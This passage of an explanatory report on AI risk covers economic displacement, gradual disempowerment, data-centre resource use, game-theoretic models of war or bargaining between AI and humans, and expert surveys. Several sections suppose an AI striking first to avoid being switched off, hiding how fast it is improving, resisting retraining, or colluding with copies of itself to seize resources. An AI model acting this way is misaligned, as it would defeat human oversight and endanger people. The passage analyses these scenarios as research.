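| Korinek and Stiglitz | They fall while land and energy prices rise | Early on, while there are few machines |
| Barnett | They may rise for years, then probably fall below subsistence | While technology improves fast enough to make up for scarce land and energy |
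| Restrepo | They approach the value of the computing power that could do the job | If that computing power is worth more than the worker's food and rent |
| Hanson | They fall to the cost of running an em | Almost never |
| Comparative advantage | People always have some work worth doing | If AI labour stays scarce |

A fall in wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse and most people to become much richer anyway. They calculate that if output grew tenfold and US tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They also note that over the past century rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on social programmes, and now spend between 15 and 35 percent.

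Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have an interest in an optimistic answer. They concede that people without capital might starve, but call this risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people are citizens of other countries, and a worker in a poor country with no AI industry would depend on transfers from foreign taxpayers, who have never been nearly as generous to foreigners as to each other.

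### Gradual disempowerment

The forecast of generous transfers assumes that governments will go on caring about people whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues think this assumption is the weak point. They argue that people influence the economy and the state both through deliberate actions, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and by being needed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy and about 60 percent of income goes to labour, so businesses have to please people to get money and pay people to get anything done. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

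Besides the pressure to match faster rivals, they give three reasons why businesses would stop needing people. A company can copy a trained AI system as often as it likes, whereas each new human expert takes years to train. Employers of people also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules, few of which apply to AI. Finally, once people expect machines to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which increases the need for machines.

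Standard economic statistics might not show that people were being priced out. The economy could grow quickly while a growing share of its output went into computing centres that do nothing for people. Companies might stop making some goods that take a lot of land or energy because people had become such a small market, even while entertainment stayed cheap. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a simplified scenario in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a decade of rising wages would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

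Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so the most destructive ones tended to die out along with the communities that adopted them. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever even though they have little influence over the states they live in.

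The economy, culture and the state can normally correct each other. For example, voters who lose their jobs can demand new taxes. But companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans' loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

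Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's essay gives some reasons to doubt this. If the rich could control politics, they argue, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. They also cite Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce but only citizens qualify for most benefits. The state hardly needs its citizens' labour but still pays them very well, which is a good counterexample to the claim that governments look after only the people whose work they need. But Qatar is a monarchy in which citizens have little say, so their position is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' relative disempowerment than to an escape from it. The migrants, who do nearly all the work, have even less influence.

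One could also object that people would notice, since anyone with an honest AI adviser could ask whether a policy would take away their influence, and vote accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues answer that whoever resists the pressure loses to someone who doesn't. That is more convincing for rival countries than for companies within one country, because a government can tax every company equally, so that paying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic competitors.

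If people own every AI system and the systems do what their owners want, the owners would presumably prefer houses and holidays to useless computing centres. The centres might still be built, for two reasons. First, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Second, companies that reinvest more grow faster. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn 20 percent a year on their assets, but one reinvests all its earnings while the other pays half to its shareholders. After 30 years the first is nearly 14 times as large as the second. Companies that spend the least on people could therefore come to own most of the economy, even if most owners would have preferred dividends.

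### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks applied this reasoning to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop the ones that do badly. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to keep whichever systems get results, including some that deceive people or gain power, so such systems could become common even if no developer wants them.

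But developers also choose which systems to keep, much as breeders made dogs friendly by choosing which ones to breed. Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* to find out when such choices are enough to make AI friendly.

In the model, a copy of an AI system can either put all its resources into making more copies or grow more slowly and do something useful for people. Occasionally, a failure hits every copy of a system at once, for example through a flaw in their shared software. People can then restore some of the copies, and they favour those that have been useful. Helping people therefore slows a copy's growth a little in normal times but makes it more likely to be restored after a failure. Selection can favour some helpfulness for this reason alone, even if no copy cares about people.

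If people can tell perfectly which copies have helped them, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p) · h · N/H

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and deployment, c is the share of growth that a helpful copy gives up, and h is how many copies survive a failure, per existing copy, without human help. N is the number of copies, and H is the number that people can restore.

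Lo and Zhao's simulations use a 5 percent chance of failure, a cost of 10 percent and h = 0.5. With these values, selection favours 45 percent helpful activity when there are a tenth as many copies as people can restore, 26 percent when there are half as many, and under 3 percent when the numbers are equal. With 10 percent more copies than people can restore, selection favours no helpful activity. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. There are too many copies for human help to matter much to each one, even though people are no worse at restoring them and the AI is no better at surviving alone.

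Dilution eventually drives the human population to zero if two further conditions hold. The AI population must be able to grow faster than the human population without human help, and completely selfish AI must do enough harm to outweigh normal human population growth. If AI can't recover from failures by itself, it can't wipe people out, because its own numbers collapse as the human population declines. In another simulation, where one repair could fix every copy, people escaped decline within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs with the same starting conditions. The outcome depended on when the failures happened.

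Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI reduces human population growth, and acknowledge that they don't derive this from prices, production or competition for land, so their model can't show that AI would price people out. It does show that if a growing AI population harmed people in this way, people's ability to reward helpful systems might not protect them. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of p, c or h.

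### Electricity, water and land today

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or roughly 1.5 percent of what the world generated. Only part of this was for AI. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, nearly twice the 2025 figure.

The world generates around 31,000 TWh a year, and it takes six doublings to get there from 485:

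485 → 970 → 1,940 → 3,880 → 7,760 → 15,520 → 31,040

If data centres' electricity use doubled every five years, it would match the world's current generation by about 2055. If world generation also grew by 3 percent a year, catching up would take about 40 years. If data centres' use doubled every year, it would reach today's total in six years, but nobody can build power stations nearly that fast.

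Data centres can raise electricity prices long before they use most of the electricity, because their demand is concentrated in a few places. The grid operator PJM, which serves all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough power stations for future demand. The main price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's cost, well over half, to data centres, and utilities pass such costs on to households.

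New customers don't always make electricity more expensive. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that US states where demand had grown tended to have smaller price increases, because more customers were sharing the fixed costs of the grid. A large new customer helps pay for the grid when there is spare capacity, but competes with everyone else for power when the grid is full.

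Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. During such a pause, a company waiting for approval can't get ahead by offering more money, as it could in a market. Governments that are willing to delay companies can therefore keep households from being outbid, at least for a while.

Water is mostly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly 0.1% of the country's public water supply. Power stations used far more to generate the data centres' electricity. A large data centre can still compete seriously for water in a dry county.

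Land for data centre buildings is a minor issue so far, but land for their energy supply could eventually matter more. A square kilometre of solar panels yields roughly 100 gigawatt-hours a year, so supplying all of today's data centres would take about 5,000 square kilometres. If their electricity use doubled six times, they would need about 310,000 square kilometres, an area equal to 2 percent of the world's cropland. It would have to double nearly twelve times before the panels covered as much land as all the world's crops, and the panels could go in deserts. Data centres are therefore very unlikely to outbid farmers for most farmland in the next few decades, unless their electricity use grows far faster than the International Energy Agency expects.

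All of this is competition between human buyers. Companies owned by people buy the electricity to sell services to other people, and no AI system is bidding on its own behalf. High bills are evidence that demand for computing can raise the price of a necessity, but not that machines have begun to displace people as consumers. A household that pays more for power may also benefit from the services.

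### Experiments with agents that share a scarce resource

AI agents may soon make more of the decisions about when to use shared resources, such as when to charge a car or use a wireless channel. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested how seven small language models behaved when they shared a limited resource. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. The resource could serve between one and six agents, and it overloaded if more tried to use it than it could serve. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds, but not the resource's capacity.

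Johnson compared five kinds of groups. The simplest had identical agents that couldn't learn, and the most sophisticated had different models that learned from experience and formed factions. The simplest group overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than four agents, but the more sophisticated groups did better, and almost never overloaded it, when it could serve four or more. The switch happened at a capacity of about half the number of agents, including in tests with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson reports that larger commercial models did even worse than small ones in the same game.

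The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sophisticated agents. Johnson had the simplest agents try to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, which gave them information the others lacked. When the resource had capacity for only one agent, the simple group's calculated overload rate was 26 percent, while the group with factions overloaded it 91.5 percent of the time. Part of that gap may come from the simple agents' extra information rather than the other group's intelligence.

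Some agents in the group with factions won 84 percent of their rounds in that setting. Most of these wins must have come from holding back, because an agent also won a round if it stayed out while the resource overloaded. The game shows that agents can waste a scarce resource by getting in each other's way. This is a different problem from machines outbidding people for it, since the game had no prices, property or human players.

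## Whether AI and humans would fight over resources or divide them

A landowner keeps a farm only as long as someone will stop others from taking it. Police and courts normally do this, with armed force if necessary. If AI systems came to control that force, a land title, a pension or a share in an AI company would protect its owner only if the systems respected it. Once wages have fallen, most ways of keeping people fed depend on property or taxes, so people would need a reason to expect stronger AI systems to leave them some resources. One possible reason is that even the winning side loses resources in a fight.

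### What each side gains by avoiding a war

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of the argument that two sides can do better by bargaining than by fighting in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want. If they agreed beforehand on roughly the division that a war would produce, they could share what the war would have destroyed.

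Count all the resources in dispute as 1. Suppose the AI side has a 90 percent chance of winning everything, and a war would cost each side 0.05. By fighting, the AI side can expect 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and people can expect 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. People therefore gain from any peace that gives them more than 5 percent, and the AI side gains from any peace that gives people less than 15 percent. Any human share between 5 and 15 percent is better for both than war. In general, if *p* is the AI side's chance of winning and *c* is each side's cost,

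(1 − p) − c(people) < human share < (1 − p) + c(AI)

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the sum of their costs of war, so some deal always exists if war is costly and they agree on each side's chance of winning.

Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities. In his version, a war destroys a fixed fraction of everything, whoever wins. If it destroys 10 percent, the range in the example moves to between 9 and 19 percent. (The paper misstates one end of the range, but these figures follow from its formulas for the value of war.)

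The model predicts peace, but people might get very little of the resources. Their share can't exceed their chance of winning a war plus the damage they could do to the other side, measured as a fraction of the resources in dispute. If an AI had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and people could do only 0.1 percent damage, they would get at most 0.2 percent. If the resources were today's food supply, that would feed about 16 million people.

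### What AI systems would lose without people

In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, the researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar deny that AI and humans are competing for resources, or that AI would win if they were. They point out that AI systems can't maintain themselves and depend on people for energy, raw materials, chips and networks. They also argue that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

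The bargaining model can show how much an AI's need for human maintenance would strengthen people's position. Suppose an AI that defeated people would lose 60 percent of all resources because nobody was left to repair power stations or make chips. War would then be worth only 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 to the AI, so it would do better to keep the peace even if people kept almost 70 percent. If robots later took over the repairs and the loss fell back to 5 percent, people could get no more than 15 percent.

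Richards and his co-authors accept that an AI might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were fully automated. AI's dependence on people may therefore be temporary, like a machine army's need for human mechanics. Critics point out that governments have economic and military reasons to automate more of this work, though that doesn't establish how soon it would happen. The point about plants is weaker, because it shows only that a species can cause extinctions without being intelligent. Intelligence may still help, as it did when people wiped out California's grizzly bears.

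### Why the two sides might not agree

Fearon argues that wars happen despite the losses they cause because bargaining can fail, and one reason it fails is hidden information. Suppose people believe they have a 30 percent chance of winning, the AI puts their chance at 10 percent, and each side expects fighting to destroy value equal to 5 percent of the resources. People will refuse any share below 25 percent, and the AI will offer them no more than 15 percent. With these losses, the two sides can agree only if people's estimate of their own chance is at most ten percentage points higher than the AI's.

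AI and humans can't settle a dispute over resources simply by telling each other how strong they are. Each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a secret weapon may help the other side prepare for it.

Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually bad between people and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between them to learn from. The same weapon could also affect each side differently, since a virus that kills people does nothing to a computer. He concedes that uncertainty need not lead to disagreement, because both sides might make the same vague estimate. But he expects people to be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. A leader who shares that doubt will see no need to bargain.

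An AI that wanted a deal could correct this overconfidence by demonstrating what it can do. But the demonstration might also convince people to attack before the AI became stronger.

Bargains can also fail because the two sides want something they can't divide, such as a throne. This is probably a minor problem in a dispute over resources, because the sides can split land, energy and chips, and one can pay the other for anything they can't split.

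### When one side is getting stronger

A commitment problem arises when one side will later be able to break a deal and cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose people and an AI must divide resources worth 1 in this decade and another 1 in the next. The AI has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now but would have a 95 percent chance next decade. Each side loses 0.05 by fighting a war, and the winner of a war now keeps everything in both decades.

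If people attack now, they can expect

0.6 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.15

If they keep the peace, the most they can get this decade is everything, which is 1. Next decade the AI could expect 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from a war, so it will insist on at least that much and leave people no more than 0.10. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.10 = 1.10

People do better by attacking, even if the AI offers them everything it has this decade.

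Both sides would do better under a deal that gave people 1.20 in total and the AI 0.80 than in a war, which gives the AI only 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.75. But the deal fails because people would have to receive at least 0.20 of their 1.20 in the second decade, when the AI could take back all but 0.10 and nobody could make it keep its word.

How much stronger the AI becomes makes a large difference:

| AI's chance of winning next decade | Most that people can get from peace | What people expect from attacking now |
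|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 95% | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 1.06 | 1.15 |

A limit on the AI's growth could thus prevent a war even if it left the AI much stronger than people. Goldstein recommends such limits, particularly on AI systems that improve other AI systems. People's present strength also matters, because if their chance of winning now were below 57.5 percent instead of 60, they would do better to accept 1.10 than to fight.

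Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power. Models improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI that speeds up AI research could make progress much faster. Sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because when the balance changes slowly, the two sides can renegotiate as they go. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons.

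People could attack an AI just by switching it off, which would be easy if they still had the ability and may be wise. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first, at least if surprise would improve its chances. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk had neglected this motive, and that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat. The AI could also hide how fast it was improving, since people will attack early only if they see the shift in power coming. Better tests of AI capabilities, another of Goldstein's recommendations, would make wars from overconfidence less likely, but they could also reveal a shift that gives people a reason to attack.

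Some deals would change the balance of power between AI and humans. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, while agreeing to let an AI improve itself would weaken people. Even a compromise that allows a little self-improvement would shift the balance slightly, and the AI could use its new strength to demand more.

Goldstein treats AI systems as a single side and describes how they might become one. They could strike against the companies that use them, pool money online, and eventually run their own police and collect taxes. In a country with a weak government, they could fight a civil war. But states with rival AI systems might equally fight each other, with people and machines on both sides, and a two-player model is of little use for analyzing that case.

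### Keeping a war limited

If a war started, AI and humans might still prefer to limit it. Goldstein models this choice as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

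In wars between people, both sides often rely on conspicuous boundaries to predict which limits the other will observe. The economist Thomas Schelling's examples include coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best if they protect both sides equally. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. People would then have no similar targets to spare in return for the AI sparing their cities. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would at least have a border to fight over.

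This is a weaker reason to expect war than the commitment problem, because it concerns how a war would escalate. It also assumes that the AI side depends on computers people can reach, in which case both sides would have something valuable to protect. They could agree to spare a specific data centre if a specific city were spared in return, much as the physicist Leo Szilard proposed "price lists" for nuclear war.

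### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems with human-level abilities should have the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already do. They propose these rights to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

They start with a game between an AI whose goals conflict with people's and the people who own it. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first:

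| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game about delegating decisions to software, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get in peace. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law encourages companies to do this. A company owns everything its AI produces, so an AI that shares 40 percent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

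A law against deleting AI systems may not be enough to prevent conflict. In the game, the law would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 when people exploit it, or the AI would rebel. It would also have to leave people more than 3,000, or they would gain nothing by exploiting the AI. Both conditions can be met if an unopposed attack by people is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999, and nobody can measure the real values. People would also have to give up some gains to keep the law, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep it.

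Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Courts could enforce such a contract, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke it. Salib and Goldstein assume each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

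The first gap in this argument is that Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and peace never beats attack. An AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would need about 83 trades a year for peace to be the better choice. A busy economy would easily provide that many, so the argument holds if trade is frequent and the AI is reasonably patient.

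A more serious problem is that the model keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000 however rich the world becomes. After thousands of trades there would be more to seize, and the AI might be stronger too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people trade computing power to the AI, which it could use to improve its chances in a later war. Trade would then shift power toward the AI as in the two-decade example, but more slowly. An AI that expected to win easily in the end might trade honestly for years and then attack.

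Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, the game has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, keeping the peace is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to keep it. If peace is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17 percent is enough. More trade therefore reduces the trust each side needs but doesn't eliminate it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law can help by giving everyone a shared expectation of how others will behave.

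They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade changes incentives, but neither group in these cases was about to become able to do all of the other's work.

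### What people would have to sell

People could at first sell land and other resources to AI systems, but only once. After that, peace would depend on people selling their labour. Salib and Goldstein think people might stay better than machines at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, for longer than many expect. If AI became better at everything, people could still have a comparative advantage, but that guarantees only some worthwhile work, not a living wage, as explained in the discussion of wages.

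Salib and Goldstein add that the answer depends on what the AI is short of. For example, an AI might want to find as many prime numbers as possible and need someone to look after its servers. Using a robot would take 1 unit of chip time and 2 units of energy. Hiring a person would take no chip time but 10 units of energy, mostly to produce the person's food and heat their home.

| | Cost of the robot | Cost of the person |
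|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce (chip time costs 100 a unit, energy 1) | 102 | 10 |
| Energy is scarce (chip time costs 1 a unit, energy 100) | 201 | 1,000 |

If chips are scarce, the AI saves a lot by hiring a person, and it could pay well. If energy is scarce and people and machines compete for it, hiring a person wastes what the AI most needs. Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal fails in that case, because the AI would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

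Collusion between AI systems could also undo a peaceful division of resources. A single AI that broke the law would risk opposition from people and from all the other AI systems that profit from trading with them. But a million copies of one system with the same goals might act together, and then no other system would oppose them. Because of this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves. They would also withhold rights to self-improvement and extensive privacy. However, people could enforce these limits only while they controlled the computers, and they would lose that control if AI systems disempowered them.

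### Whether AI systems would protect people's property

AI systems with different goals might protect human property to keep their own secure. Suppose ten equally strong systems each own 9 percent of everything and people own the other 10 percent. If the systems seized people's share and divided it equally, each would own 10 percent. But a system that helped break property law might be the next to lose everything. If the chance of that were more than 10 percent, its expected share would be larger if it left people's property alone.

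Workers could take the savings of everyone over 80, but they expect to be old themselves. AI systems likewise become outdated as newer models replace them, so they might want a rule that protects owners who are no longer useful.

The result depends on how much people own. If people held half of everything and the ten systems held 5 percent each, seizing the human share would double each system's holdings, and each would gain from it unless its chance of being the next target was above 50 percent. People would be safest from seizure if they owned little, but that wouldn't reassure anyone worried about people becoming poorer.

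AI systems might also agree to respect each other's property and nobody else's. European settlers in North America strictly enforced property law among themselves while they took land from Indigenous peoples. The difference between people and machines would be at least as easy to recognise as the boundaries in Schelling's examples, so a coalition of AI systems could rob people without its members expecting to be robbed next. The argument that AI systems would respect human property for fear of setting a precedent is therefore strongest if property law has no clear exceptions that they could agree on.

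### Whether an AI would leave people the sunlight

Goldstein, both alone and with Salib, sets aside the case of an AI so powerful that people could neither resist it nor offer it anything. Goldstein compares that case to people stepping on anthills. The remaining hope would be that such an AI had so much it wouldn't bother to take the little that people need.

The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system could leave people all of their sunlight and still have access to nearly all of the Sun's energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that it would take the sunlight anyway. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man would hardly notice the loss, but that gives him no reason to hand over the money. An AI that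 always benefits from more energy would likewise need some reason to leave people even this small share.

People could give the AI a reason to leave them the sunlight by being ready to resist. If overcoming their resistance would use up even one billionth of the AI's resources, it would lose more than it gained by taking the sunlight. But this works only once the AI has expanded into space. Before then, the Earth's land and energy would be nearly all the resources available to it, and it might want them to expand faster. People would therefore be in most danger early on, when the AI was weaker but needed what they had.

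The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason why an AI might spare people. He thinks very slight concern for them would be enough. People spend a little on protecting animals they have no use for, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up a trace of the same attitude.

Whether a trace of concern for people is enough depends on how the AI weighs it against its other goals. Suppose each extra unit of energy is worth less to the AI the more it has already given to the same use, whether that use is its main goal or people. With logarithmic values, for example, it would divide its energy in proportion to how much it cared about each. If it cared about people one billionth as much as about its main goal, it would give them about one billionth of its energy, which is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But if every unit is always worth the same to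 it, as each bit was to the agent in the world of bits, it gives everything to its main goal, which it values more, and people get nothing.

Nobody knows whether a powerful AI would divide its resources among several goals or put them all into one. Most people divide theirs, and systems trained on human writing may resemble them. But the AI would also have to care about humans in the right way, since it might satisfy its concern for them by keeping a few thousand people in good health and using the rest of the Earth for something else.

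People could receive a generous share of resources and still be disempowered by the definition used here, because they would keep it only as long as the AI let them. With 0.01 percent of the Sun's output, for example, they would have about 220,000 times as much energy as Earth now receives from sunlight. Some participants in this debate refuse to call that outcome a catastrophe, while others care mainly about who controls the remaining 99.99 percent.

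## How likely the scenarios are judged to be

Most published estimates cover AI catastrophe in general, or broad kinds of it such as war. Few researchers have estimated the probability of either scenario alone, so the general estimates are useful only to the extent that one can tell how much of the estimated risk comes from autonomous weapons or from AI competition for resources.

### Safety researchers in 2020

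In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they thought most likely, and 75 (56 percent) replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and assigned probabilities to five scenarios and "other".

| Scenario | What happens | Bearing on weapons and resources |
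|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Could involve seizing both |
| Influence-seeking AI | Several systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Could involve seizing both |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI pursues what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Closest to gradual loss of influence over the economy |
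| War | AI developments worsen a war between humans | Weapons |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Weapons, and perhaps rule by a small group |

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Few individuals thought the five scenarios were about equally likely, even though the medians were close. Almost two-thirds gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the five, and every scenario was given 70 percent or more by at least one respondent. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a seven-point scale, where 0 meant picking answers at random and 6 meant being as certain as one is about a fair die.

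The answers assume a catastrophe, so they don't show how likely any scenario is overall. Suppose two people both give war 12 percent. If one puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent, the first is giving a catastrophic war a 0.12 percent chance and the second a 6 percent chance.

Clarke and colleagues did not ask about autonomous weapons separately from nuclear and other weapons. None of their scenarios had AI pricing people out of land and energy while every system obeys its owner. They also didn't ask about losses that end after fifty years, or that leave people much worse off without being existential catastrophes. Respondents may have counted some of these outcomes under "other", where they described things like failures of automated infrastructure and a gradual erosion of institutions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that writers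 on AI risk often neglect catastrophes that build up through many smaller disruptions.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and long before the strike on Zaporizhzhia or the break-in at Hugging Face. Sixty-nine percent said they had already lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. They may have done so because they came to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, rather than because they found the scenario less plausible in itself.

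### The wider field in 2024

AI Impacts has run a much larger survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that about 10 percent responded. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 percent.

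A change of mind among a fairly small group could have doubled the median from 5 to 10 percent, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. AI Impacts also gives the median in an earlier survey as 5 to 10 percent.

The main question asks for a single estimate covering extinction, rule by a dictator backed by AI, and permanent exclusion from the economy. In its 2023 round, AI Impacts also asked about narrower scenarios, but it asked how much concern they deserved, not how likely they were. More than 70 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a similar share did so for AI worsening economic inequality. Both scenarios are relevant here, but a person can be extremely concerned about something they think has a 2 percent chance of happening, and can worry about inequality without expecting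 anyone to starve.

Similarly, most of the 103 researchers whom the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026 saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, and this answer could cover anything from fraud to armies of autonomous weapons.

### Who gets asked

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises the concern that people who find the subject silly may not have responded to two earlier surveys about it. In one, from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7 percent.

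The low response rate in 2024 means the results could be heavily biased. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question about extinction or disempowerment, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, the share among all those invited would be about 4 percent. That assumption is extreme, and the bias could also run in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its names.

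Some of those researchers give higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He was speaking in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

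Even a better sample of AI researchers would lack some of the relevant expertise. AI researchers know more than most people about how training could go wrong, but they have no special knowledge of political questions, such as whether an army would fire on a crowd or a parliament would tax AI companies to feed the unemployed. None of these surveys set out to sample military historians or economists.

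### Martin's scores for war and weapons

Samuel Martin turned the non-takeover parts of the 2020 survey, including all the written descriptions of "other" scenarios, into detailed stories. He scored these stories from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent large-scale suffering. Plausibility is how likely the story is in a world where AI has transformed the economy but has not taken over. Severity is how likely the story is to end in existential catastrophe if it happens, with 10 meaning certainty.

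| Story | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 Second War: the US and China fight over Taiwan with weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| Catalytic Conflict: a false alarm from automated monitoring leads to nuclear war | 5 | 7 |
| 21st Century Visigoths: cheap, very destructive weapons spread to small groups | 5 | 8 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act: a company uses obedient AI to take over the world | 3 | 4 |
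| Misaligned Metrics: unreliable AI spreads through business and government | 7 | 2 |

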